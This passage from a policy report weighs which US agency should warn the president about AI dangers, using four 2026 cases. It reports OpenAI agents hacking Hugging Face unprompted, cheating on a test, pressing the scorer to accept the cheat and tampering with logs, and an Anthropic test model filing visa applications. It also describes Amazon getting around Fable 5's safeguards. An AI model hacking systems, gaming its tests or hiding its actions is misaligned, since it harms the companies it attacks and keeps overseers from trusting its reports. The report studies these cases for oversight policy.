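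The laboratories' pay makes it hard to hire experts in AI research. Livermore advertised an analyst job at about $133,000 to $205,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The department could borrow specialists from CAISI, whose staff already test frontier models. But if the best judges of AI research came from CAISI, that would be a reason to leave the technical work there and use the laboratories only for nuclear and other scientific risks.

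### Testing its own partners

The Energy Department would face the same kind of conflict as its forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said the commission could not do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Genesis Mission could put the department in a similar position with AI companies, because the mission needs their models to meet its goal for science. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most frontier models, has committed computing resources and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The department has also offered land at four of its sites for private AI data centers. An energy secretary who told the president that a partner was losing control of its AI might damage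 one of the department's most prominent programs.

Genesis could also compete with testing for money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) reported that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, had denied diverting other research funds to it. A testing program without its own budget would probably face the same dispute over whether Genesis was taking its money.

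There is no public evidence that any partnership has softened a test result, and working together may give the companies more reason to trust the department's scientists. Congress could reduce the conflict by placing the evaluation program in the NNSA, away from Gil's office. The NNSA would be a better place for it than the department's intelligence office, because Executive Order 12333 limits what intelligence agencies may keep about American companies.

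### From the laboratory to the president

A warning about a foreign laboratory would have a fairly short route to the president. An analyst at Livermore would send it to the department's intelligence office in Washington, which briefs the energy secretary and deputy secretary every day. Unlike the commerce secretary, the energy secretary is a member of the National Security Council by law and could take the warning straight to the president. The office also runs an operations center with a round-the-clock, top-secret link to the White House. It could dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate, which CAISI could not.

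Other agencies sponsor much of the field elements' intelligence work and decide what they need from it. If the CIA paid Livermore to study Chinese missiles, the lab might have nobody free to study Chinese AI, and the CIA might hear of a surprising discovery before the energy secretary did. An agency that owned warning would need its own budget for AI so that it could choose what to watch.

Evidence about American models, by contrast, would start with the department's testers under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and the bill would not require them to share it with the intelligence office. The secretary would have to bring the two groups' evidence together while also running the nuclear stockpile and the government's energy policy.

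### Seventeen laboratories and one judgement

Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, and some are old rivals. The government opened Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. That rivalry is useful for checking a difficult claim, since two laboratories could test the same model separately and each would be motivated to find the other's mistakes. But no laboratory director can speak for the others, so the owner would have to be an official in Washington.

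Unclear responsibility has already caused problems at the department. In 1998 Clinton split its intelligence and counterintelligence work into two offices, and Congress then gave the NNSA its own counterintelligence office. One counterintelligence office answered to the energy secretary and the other to the head of the NNSA, although they shared headquarters staff. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 2002 that this arrangement weakened accountability and hindered investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024).

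The department itself called the dual structure ineffective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*. The department merged its intelligence and counterintelligence offices in 2006, and Congress let it absorb the NNSA's office too. Putting AI testing in the NNSA and AI warning in the intelligence office would risk the same confusion, unless the secretary specified in writing which office made the final judgement and how quickly the other had to share its results.

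The director of the intelligence office would be the natural choice to make that judgement. The energy secretary appoints the director with the DNI's agreement and must consult the DNI before removing them. This protection is modest, but CAISI's director has no comparable protection. The intelligence office's director could begin with foreign AI now, using analysts who already read Chinese technical papers and know how to estimate what a secret program can produce. For American AI, the director would have to rely on information that companies volunteered or that other officials could lawfully share.

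## Who in government learned first in recent AI surprises?

For four AI surprises between January 2025 and December 2026, public records show at least part of how the news reached the government. In each case, the first sign came from a company. A Chinese company released a model that shook the stock market. Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and unreleased American models exposed weaknesses in widely used encryption.

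### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office. Anyone could download R1, and it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had fully released only six weeks earlier. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day.

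Anyone could have anticipated R1 from public information. DeepSeek put a preview online in November 2024, and in late December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical paper. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023. Some officials therefore had more than a year to recognize the company's ability before it released R1.

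The country's leaders had the evidence but needed someone to explain it. DeepSeek's paper put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Many people took this as the full price of catching up with American companies, but it left out salaries, earlier experiments and buying the chips. An office responsible for warning could have pointed this out in December and told Trump's incoming advisers to expect a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek within months.

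R1 also happened to come out on the day Biden's political appointees left the government. Career analysts at ODNI, the NSA or the Energy Department would have stayed, which is a modest argument for making a permanent staff responsible for warning. CAISI had career staff too, but it didn't publish its first comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones until eight months after R1's release.

If an intelligence report predicted R1, it is probably still classified. The agencies may have anticipated R1 better than the stock market did, and the public timeline would not show it.

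### Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026

The government learned about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models early, mostly from Anthropic, and this worked fairly well as a warning about capability. The NSA had access by April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the model that month with the White House chief of staff and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Klare counts Mythos among the reasons the administration became more cautious about AI. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two months after the April meeting.

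The June surprise concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with strong protections against misuse, which Anthropic released on June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government had also helped the company test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

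Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested them too. Its researchers found a way around some of the protections and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

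eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House then asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and that the NSA agreed users could get past the safeguards. At about 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its models, an Anthropic source said. The Commerce Department's letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy had spoken to Bessent.

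The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of that day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model, and the White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. The Anthropic source said the deadline came with no earlier mention of a national security threat and no details about it.

It is also unclear how accidental the warning was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. If so, officials were looking for problems, but through a company instead of their own testers. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, including to a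 South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. On that account, Jassy's call gave the administration a reason to do something the NSA already wanted.

The news reached a cabinet secretary within hours, but the technical assessment was weak. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

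The NSA had established that the safeguards could fail. The president also needed to know whether the failure gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, and CAISI, which regularly runs the same tests on many models, was well placed to find out. Fortune's and Axios's accounts of those two days don't mention CAISI, although it belongs to the department that sent the letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

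The best defense of the decision came from a source familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed a reported problem instead of pausing access while everyone checked. An official who hears of a possible danger on Thursday cannot always wait two weeks for good tests. But an accountable warning office could still have told the White House on Friday morning how sure it was and which comparisons it had not yet made.

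After the episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards. However, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make companies less open with the government. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

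### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The earliest signs of the Hugging Face break-in appeared inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating with each other in unexpected ways during tests in May. In early July, agents compromised an internal OpenAI system and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 9 to July 13 and included more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

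According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Someone, presumably at Hugging Face, notified the FBI. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

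Hugging Face told the public on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

It made sense for the news to reach the FBI, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime. But for a warning about AI, the president would mainly have wanted to know something beyond the crime itself: the intruders were an American company's agents, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. If OpenAI had not yet noticed, the FBI may not have known these facts either. Someone needed to combine the victim's evidence, which the FBI had, with the agents' records, which OpenAI had.

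A warning office with access to OpenAI's test records could have learned in May that agents were behaving strangely in a controlled test. If it had then learned about the outage in early July, it would have seen the problem getting worse before it reached another company. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, the strange behavior would be level 1 and a real break-in at least level 2. The incident-reporting deadlines in state law are little help with early warning, because they begin to run only after something serious has happened.

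As soon as the first case was known, a single accountable official could also have asked every large developer to search its test records for similar cases. Axios notes that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests.

The fullest independent explanation came in August from two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

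Those findings matter for warning because they suggest that the agents were mostly trying to do well on a test, which calls for a different response than sabotage or espionage would. But they arrived about six weeks after the attack, too late to warn anyone about it. The investigation also concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it covered less of the earlier behavior that would have given the most notice. Still, three people did useful work in six days because the company gave them access. CAISI or the NSA could do the same if a company invited them or a law granted them access without an invitation.

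### Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026

The cryptography case comes closest to how warning is supposed to work. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

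The leading AI companies told the government about their progress long before they told the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the administration and the companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

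On December 2 the government publicly urged organizations to move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Officials had a specific danger to warn about, specialists who could judge it, and a remedy that NIST had already published, a combination that few warnings about AI will have.

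Outsiders can't tell how quickly the warning reached the government or the president. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery, and it is not public when the president first heard. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice of Clayton in October to lead the White House's AI task force. If so, the president's circle probably knew something about that work by then. But this is a journalist's inference about Trump's motives, and it doesn't show that anyone had briefed him on these weaknesses.

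Accounts differ on what the government asked of the companies before its public warning. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

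In their statement, the companies neither confirm nor deny a request. They do endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing down. Two news organizations reported a request, so some form of it was probably made, but its terms are uncertain.

The case gives mixed evidence about the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency reads foreign communications, and better encryption makes that harder, so its public advice to upgrade suggests that its defensive mission took priority. But if the companies confined their research to a team working closely with the NSA, the agency would gain more control over who knew about the flaws. CAISI also heard from the companies, which helps because its parent, NIST, wrote the standards that organizations are now adopting and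 does no codebreaking.

The companies also knew whom to call, because the United States has employed codebreakers for more than a century and most of its codebreakers now work for the NSA. An AI laboratory that discovered its AI agents were running most of its research would have no equally obvious office to tell.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Where the first sign came from | First known recipient in government | What is known about speed |
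|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | DeepSeek's public releases | White House AI staff, who were following the company | Trump responded a week after the release |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's testing | White House officials, then the Treasury secretary | Hours to reach the cabinet; about a day to the suspension |
| Hugging Face | The victim's monitoring | FBI | The FBI heard before OpenAI noticed |
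| Encryption | Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing | NSA and CAISI | Months from the first talks to the public warning |

Secret collection did not supply the first known report in any of these cases. Only R1 was a foreign surprise, and DeepSeek had published most of what an analyst needed. Testing mattered more, but companies ran the tests that led to the warnings. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before its release, but Amazon reported a way around them two days after launch. The testers may have missed it, or they may have seen something similar and thought it minor.

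The NSA has the best record of the four candidates. It checked Amazon's finding within a day and received the news about encryption directly. CAISI also heard about encryption, and its tests supported Anthropic's case for restoring Fable. CAISI tests the best models too, so VandeHei overstates the NSA's role when he calls it the only federal agency able to do so. The published accounts of the Fable and encryption cases mention neither the National Intelligence Council nor the Energy Department's laboratories. Clayton, who leads ODNI, at least took part in telling the public by issuing a statement alongside the companies' on December 5.

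The first official to hear was often someone the company already knew. Jassy was already talking to the White House, which sent him to the Treasury secretary, though a plan for AI warning would not normally start with that office. His message got through because he runs one of the largest companies in the world. A researcher at a small testing firm with the same finding might have spent that Thursday trying to work out whom to contact.

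### How far to trust four cases

Four cases are too few to rank agencies with any confidence, and they are an unusual sample because each became public. If the NSA had quietly warned the president about a Chinese model and he had acted on the warning, there might be no news story about it. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than the public knows. Some of those decisions may have followed good warnings, but outsiders can't tell good warnings from false alarms.

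Receiving a warning does not show that an office could have found the danger itself. One test is to ask what would have happened if the company had not told the government. Officials would still have learned about R1, because DeepSeek published it, and Hugging Face would still have caught the break-in. The NSA might have found a way around Fable's safeguards on its own, since it already had access to Mythos. But the NSA would have had little chance of learning what unreleased models had discovered about encryption, unless its own mathematicians had made the same discovery.

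The sample also favors the NSA. Three of the four cases involved hacking or codes, which its staff understand better than almost anyone, and none concerned whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Evidence on that question came to light through METR, a small nonprofit working at Anthropic with the company's consent, and a news report.

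## Would the CIA, the White House or a joint center do better?

The CIA recruits spies abroad but can't investigate American laboratories. The White House has had an AI task force under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) since October 2026, but the head of the task force also makes AI policy. A new joint center with staff borrowed from several agencies could avoid both problems if its members agreed on who makes the final judgement.

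### What the CIA could add

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that AGI could be "a true game changer" for intelligence and national security, especially in cyberspace and drone warfare. The newspaper described preventing technological surprise as a central aim of the agency's preparations, which is close to a warning mission for foreign AI. Ellis said the effort includes the Directorate of Science and Technology, the agency's in-house research labs, and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in startups whose products might help spies. He would not say which routes to AGI they were studying.

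According to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China is pursuing several routes to advanced AI, including large language models, brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns by controlling robots, and it is testing some of these ideas in a pilot program in Wuhan. Language models have produced much more so far, so the other routes probably deserve a few indicators each rather than a large staff.

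The CIA could contribute most through human sources. CAISI's estimates of China's lag cover only models that companies have released. Unlike a satellite photograph of a data center, an engineer inside a Chinese laboratory could reveal whether the lab was holding back a stronger model, how many training runs had failed and what its managers planned next.

Such sources are hard to recruit and keep. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had broken up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen informants. When the agency published recruitment videos in Mandarin in May 2025, Chinese authorities were already telling leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal. A source may also exaggerate, so the CIA would need people who could tell a real advance from gossip.

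Ellis admitted that the intelligence agencies had not watched technological and economic targets well enough. He said the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted to change that and return the agency to stealing secrets. The CIA had already opened one mission center for China and another for technology in 2021. Outsiders can't tell how much any of this has improved the agency's knowledge of Chinese AI, since the successes would be secret.

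The CIA's legal limits rule it out for American AI and would also weaken its judgement of foreign AI. Suppose a source in Hangzhou reports that a laboratory's agents now complete a third of its week-long research tasks without help. The president would ask whether the best American company was ahead, and the CIA couldn't make the company answer. It would have to get the company's figure from another department or hope the company volunteered it.

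Giving the CIA the foreign half of the job and another agency the domestic half would create a new gap. If a Chinese company stole an American model and used it to speed up its research, the CIA might see the company progressing faster without knowing what the stolen model could do. The domestic agency would know the model's capabilities but might not know about the theft.

### The accord of September 2026

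President Trump and six AI developers signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on September 29, 2026. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence," and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order directs the executive branch to use the term.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding." According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord asks for safety controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for later legislation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also emphasizes internal controls, audits and boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating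 ambition*, says more bluntly that the terms are for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

An auditor under the accord might see a lot that a warning office would want, including records of how agents behave inside the company. But the company's own directors would hear about a problem first. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who now runs the Office of Personnel Management, and other officials defend this arrangement. They say that audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. Directors who mislead investors about a known danger can end up in court. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, though, and a board can satisfy its investors without informing the president.

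### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It would coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The DNI, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force and shares its leadership with Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Few government offices could get a warning to so many powerful people so quickly.

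The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes on February 12, 2027, though it would close on February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement.

At the same meeting, the group agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability," which could include loss of control. None of the three obviously covers how fast AI is advancing, whether it has begun to automate its own development, or how close China is.

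Michael was given the job most relevant to warning. He will build a system through which laboratories tell the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders then announced that "delayed notification" and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated."

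They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late, and according to a White House account of the October 15 meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules. The administration could still punish a company by other means, as it showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. A known penalty for late reporting would be better for warning than an unpredictable one, because a company that fears losing its product might tell the government as little as possible.

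Like the state laws on incident reporting, Michael's system would miss fast progress that harmed nobody. Michael could close much of that gap by asking companies for a short monthly report on internal research alongside their incident reports.

Curi describes two camps inside the administration. Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models, which Curi says the Commerce Department manages. Michael and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks worry that regulation could slow development or reduce competition. Companies might speak more freely to an official who is unlikely to regulate them. But Michael might be slow to treat a report as alarming, because an alarm would strengthen the camp that favors some oversight.

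Kupor told Curi that the group's obligation was to show Americans that AI "is good" while taking their anxieties seriously. That is a normal aim for policymakers, but a warning officer can't start from it, because some of the evidence may show that a particular AI system is dangerous.

Kupor also argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date and might have unintended effects. He has a point about indicators, which the office responsible for warning would need to revise as models changed. But a president could order one office to warn about AI and still let it change its indicators.

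The group does not appear to have published any recommendations as of early December. Clayton's December 5 public statement about weaknesses in encryption shows he is willing to speak about AI risks, at least when the companies have already decided to disclose them. Kupor said in October that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several agencies. If the group divided warning the same way, it would mostly preserve the current arrangement.

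### One official, two jobs

Clayton is both the government's chief intelligence adviser and one of its main AI policymakers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that the new role involves running broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the accord.

Suppose that in January 2027 Clayton is about to recommend that companies continue to police themselves, and an analyst brings him a warning that one of the six signatories is probably losing control of an internal model. The warning would be evidence that the accord he was defending was failing. He could weaken the warning without lying, by asking for another week of testing or moving the 70% probability from the first sentence to the fourth page. A DNI who wanted stricter rules would have the opposite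 incentive, to make a weak warning sound strong.

The classic argument for keeping intelligence analysis separate from policymaking comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had worked in wartime intelligence and later ran the CIA's office for national estimates. His *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) argues that analysts must be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. Once analysts have a favorite policy, they tend to notice evidence that supports it. US law likewise requires the DNI to provide intelligence that is objective and independent of political considerations.

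William Casey, director of central intelligence from 1981 to 1987, sat in President Reagan's cabinet and promoted policies that he was also supposed to assess, including secret arms sales to Iran. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the intelligence he received because the people supplying it were too involved in policy. Shultz's experience suggests that combining the two roles does harm even when an assessment is honest, because readers who oppose the policy stop believing the analysis.

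The argument against keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers is that their warnings go unheard. James Woolsey, Director of Central Intelligence from 1993 to 1995, had very little contact with President Clinton. When a small plane crashed at the White House in 1994, people joked that it was Woolsey trying to get an appointment. With so little access, he would have had difficulty delivering an urgent warning in person.

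Cuba in 1962 is a harder case for Kent, because a director with strong policy views judged the threat better than Kent's more detached analysts did. In September, Kent's office estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island. The director, John McCone, had suspected since August that it would. McCone advised President Kennedy on policy and favored a tougher line on Cuba. He reasoned that the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles arriving there were most likely meant to protect something more valuable. He cabled his staff from his honeymoon in France, urging them to reconsider, but they kept their judgement.

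McCone's case supports letting a director disagree with the analysts. It is weaker support for letting a director decide what the president sees, because McCone did not suppress his staff's estimate, and a director with equally strong views and worse instincts could have done great harm. Clayton could keep his access but give up some control. A career officer could sign each AI judgement, which could go to Wiles, Vance and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as Clayton, who could add his own view.

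That would not fully solve the problem of getting companies to share bad news. An executive negotiating the accord with Clayton may hesitate to tell him that an internal model is behaving badly, because he could use the information in the negotiation. The officer who hears such news should probably have no part in writing the rules.

### A weekly council

Jen Easterly led CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would join the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including intelligence about Chinese models.

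The council would ask which plausible explanation of the signs was the most dangerous, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge and the steps that could reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks none of this would require a new agency or law.

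Her main precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA brought technology companies and officials together to share threat information. She says it was imperfect but showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security. She also says it lacked "cadence and consequence," so she wants weekly meetings and an official who must act on them.

Her proposal would have helped in July 2026. A weekly meeting would have given OpenAI several chances to mention its agents' strange behavior before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

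But the companies in the cyber group shared information about hackers who threatened all of them, whereas on the AI council they would be describing their own unreleased models to their closest rivals. Anthropic would be unlikely to share with OpenAI the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. Competition lawyers might also object to rivals sharing such information. The companies could instead brief government staff separately and attend only the parts of the meeting about shared dangers.

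Anyone answering her question about the most dangerous plausible explanation would also need to estimate how likely that explanation was. If a group reported the worst case every week without that estimate, busy officials might stop reading the reports within a few months.

### A task force modeled on Taiwan

The fiscal 2027 intelligence bill details how agencies could share a warning job, in this case warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Senate Intelligence Committee would have the DNI and the Pentagon's intelligence chief set up the China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force within 60 days of the bill becoming law and lead it together. The other members would include the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, plus intelligence officials from the State Department, the Treasury and the military's Indo-Pacific Command.

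The task force would agree on a common set of indicators, decide what the agencies need to collect for each one, develop shared methods of analysis and build computer systems that give everyone access to the same information. It could have up to 25 full-time staff, and each member agency would also appoint a senior intelligence officer as a liaison. After 180 days it would report to Congress on the indicators and on the money and staff each agency was contributing. It would expire after five years.

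Much of this would transfer well to AI. The report on money and people would be especially useful, because nobody outside the government can now tell whether ten people or five hundred are watching for an AI breakthrough. An AI version would need CAISI, the Energy Department and the FBI as members in place of the Indo-Pacific Command and perhaps the imagery agency. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a person, 25 staff would cost about $6 million a year. That is cheap for the Pentagon but more than half of CAISI's budget, so Congress could not expect CAISI to pay for it.

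The bill would require the task force to meet at least four times a year. That may be enough for Taiwan, because military officers already watch the strait every day and would warn of an attack whether or not the task force had met. No one keeps a similar daily watch on AI. The provision also doesn't explicitly require the task force to judge whether an attack is coming or to tell the president. Other offices already do that for Taiwan, but no office does the equivalent for AI. Copying the provision for AI would give the government a good list of indicators without settling who must act on it.

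Another section of the bill would extend the DNI's intelligence-sharing responsibilities to other federal agencies the DNI considers appropriate. That could help bring CAISI into an AI task force, because CAISI is not part of an intelligence agency.

### Other ways to divide the work

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, has suggested priorities for the Super Intelligence Force, including self-regulation, the security of open-weight models and talks with China (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Daws adds that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organization for safety and security standards.

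Clayton knows this model well, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can demand records from its members and punish firms that refuse. An AI equivalent could require monthly figures, under a single definition, on how much research each company's agents do, and send them to the warning office. But FINRA is powerful because federal law requires most brokers to belong. If membership in the AI body were voluntary, a company could leave when its figures became alarming.

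In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at the think tank IAPS proposed a central receiver for evidence that a model had gained a dangerous ability. Companies and outside researchers would report to it, and it would pass important reports to the agencies able to respond. Like an emergency telephone operator, the receiver would need to know whom to alert but wouldn't have to understand the whole crisis. With such a receiver, Amazon's chief executive would not have had to raise a flaw in Fable's safeguards during a call about something else.

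Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND focus on the response after someone detects a problem. Their *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and developers agree on how to recognize a loss of control and whom to alert, then practice. Exercises would help any of these designs, because officials would discover problems such as missing contact details before a real emergency.

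In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Drexel and Withers trace the risk of AI catastrophes to new capabilities, technical safety problems, the way people build AI into larger systems, and the conditions in which companies develop it. CAISI could assess the first two, but the last includes pressure from foreign rivals, which intelligence analysts understand better. This supports drawing staff from several agencies, although Drexel and Withers were not designing a warning office.

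Senators have also considered a shared body and decided against one. In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King listed a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as possible homes for oversight of frontier models. The bill they introduced with Maggie Hassan that December would have put oversight in a single office in Commerce. They were designing a regulator, which needs one set of rules more than a warning office does, and the bill never became law.

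### Who would answer for a missed warning?

The main objection to shared ownership is that each member can assume someone else will give the warning. The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem in the government's work during the summer of 2001. The CIA and the FBI each handled part of the search for two of the future hijackers, but nobody was firmly in charge of it.

The table shows whom the president or Congress could question after each of these bodies missed a warning.

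| Design | Proposed or created by | Who would have to explain the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Trump | Clayton as chair, though warning is not an explicit part of the job |
| Weekly council | Easterly | One White House official for the response; the whole council for the assessment |
| Task force like the one for Taiwan | Senate Intelligence Committee, for Taiwan only | Two co-chairs, for coordination |
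| Industry body | Under discussion, according to Daws | The companies, for their own figures |
| Central receiver | O'Brien and colleagues | The receiver, for passing reports on |

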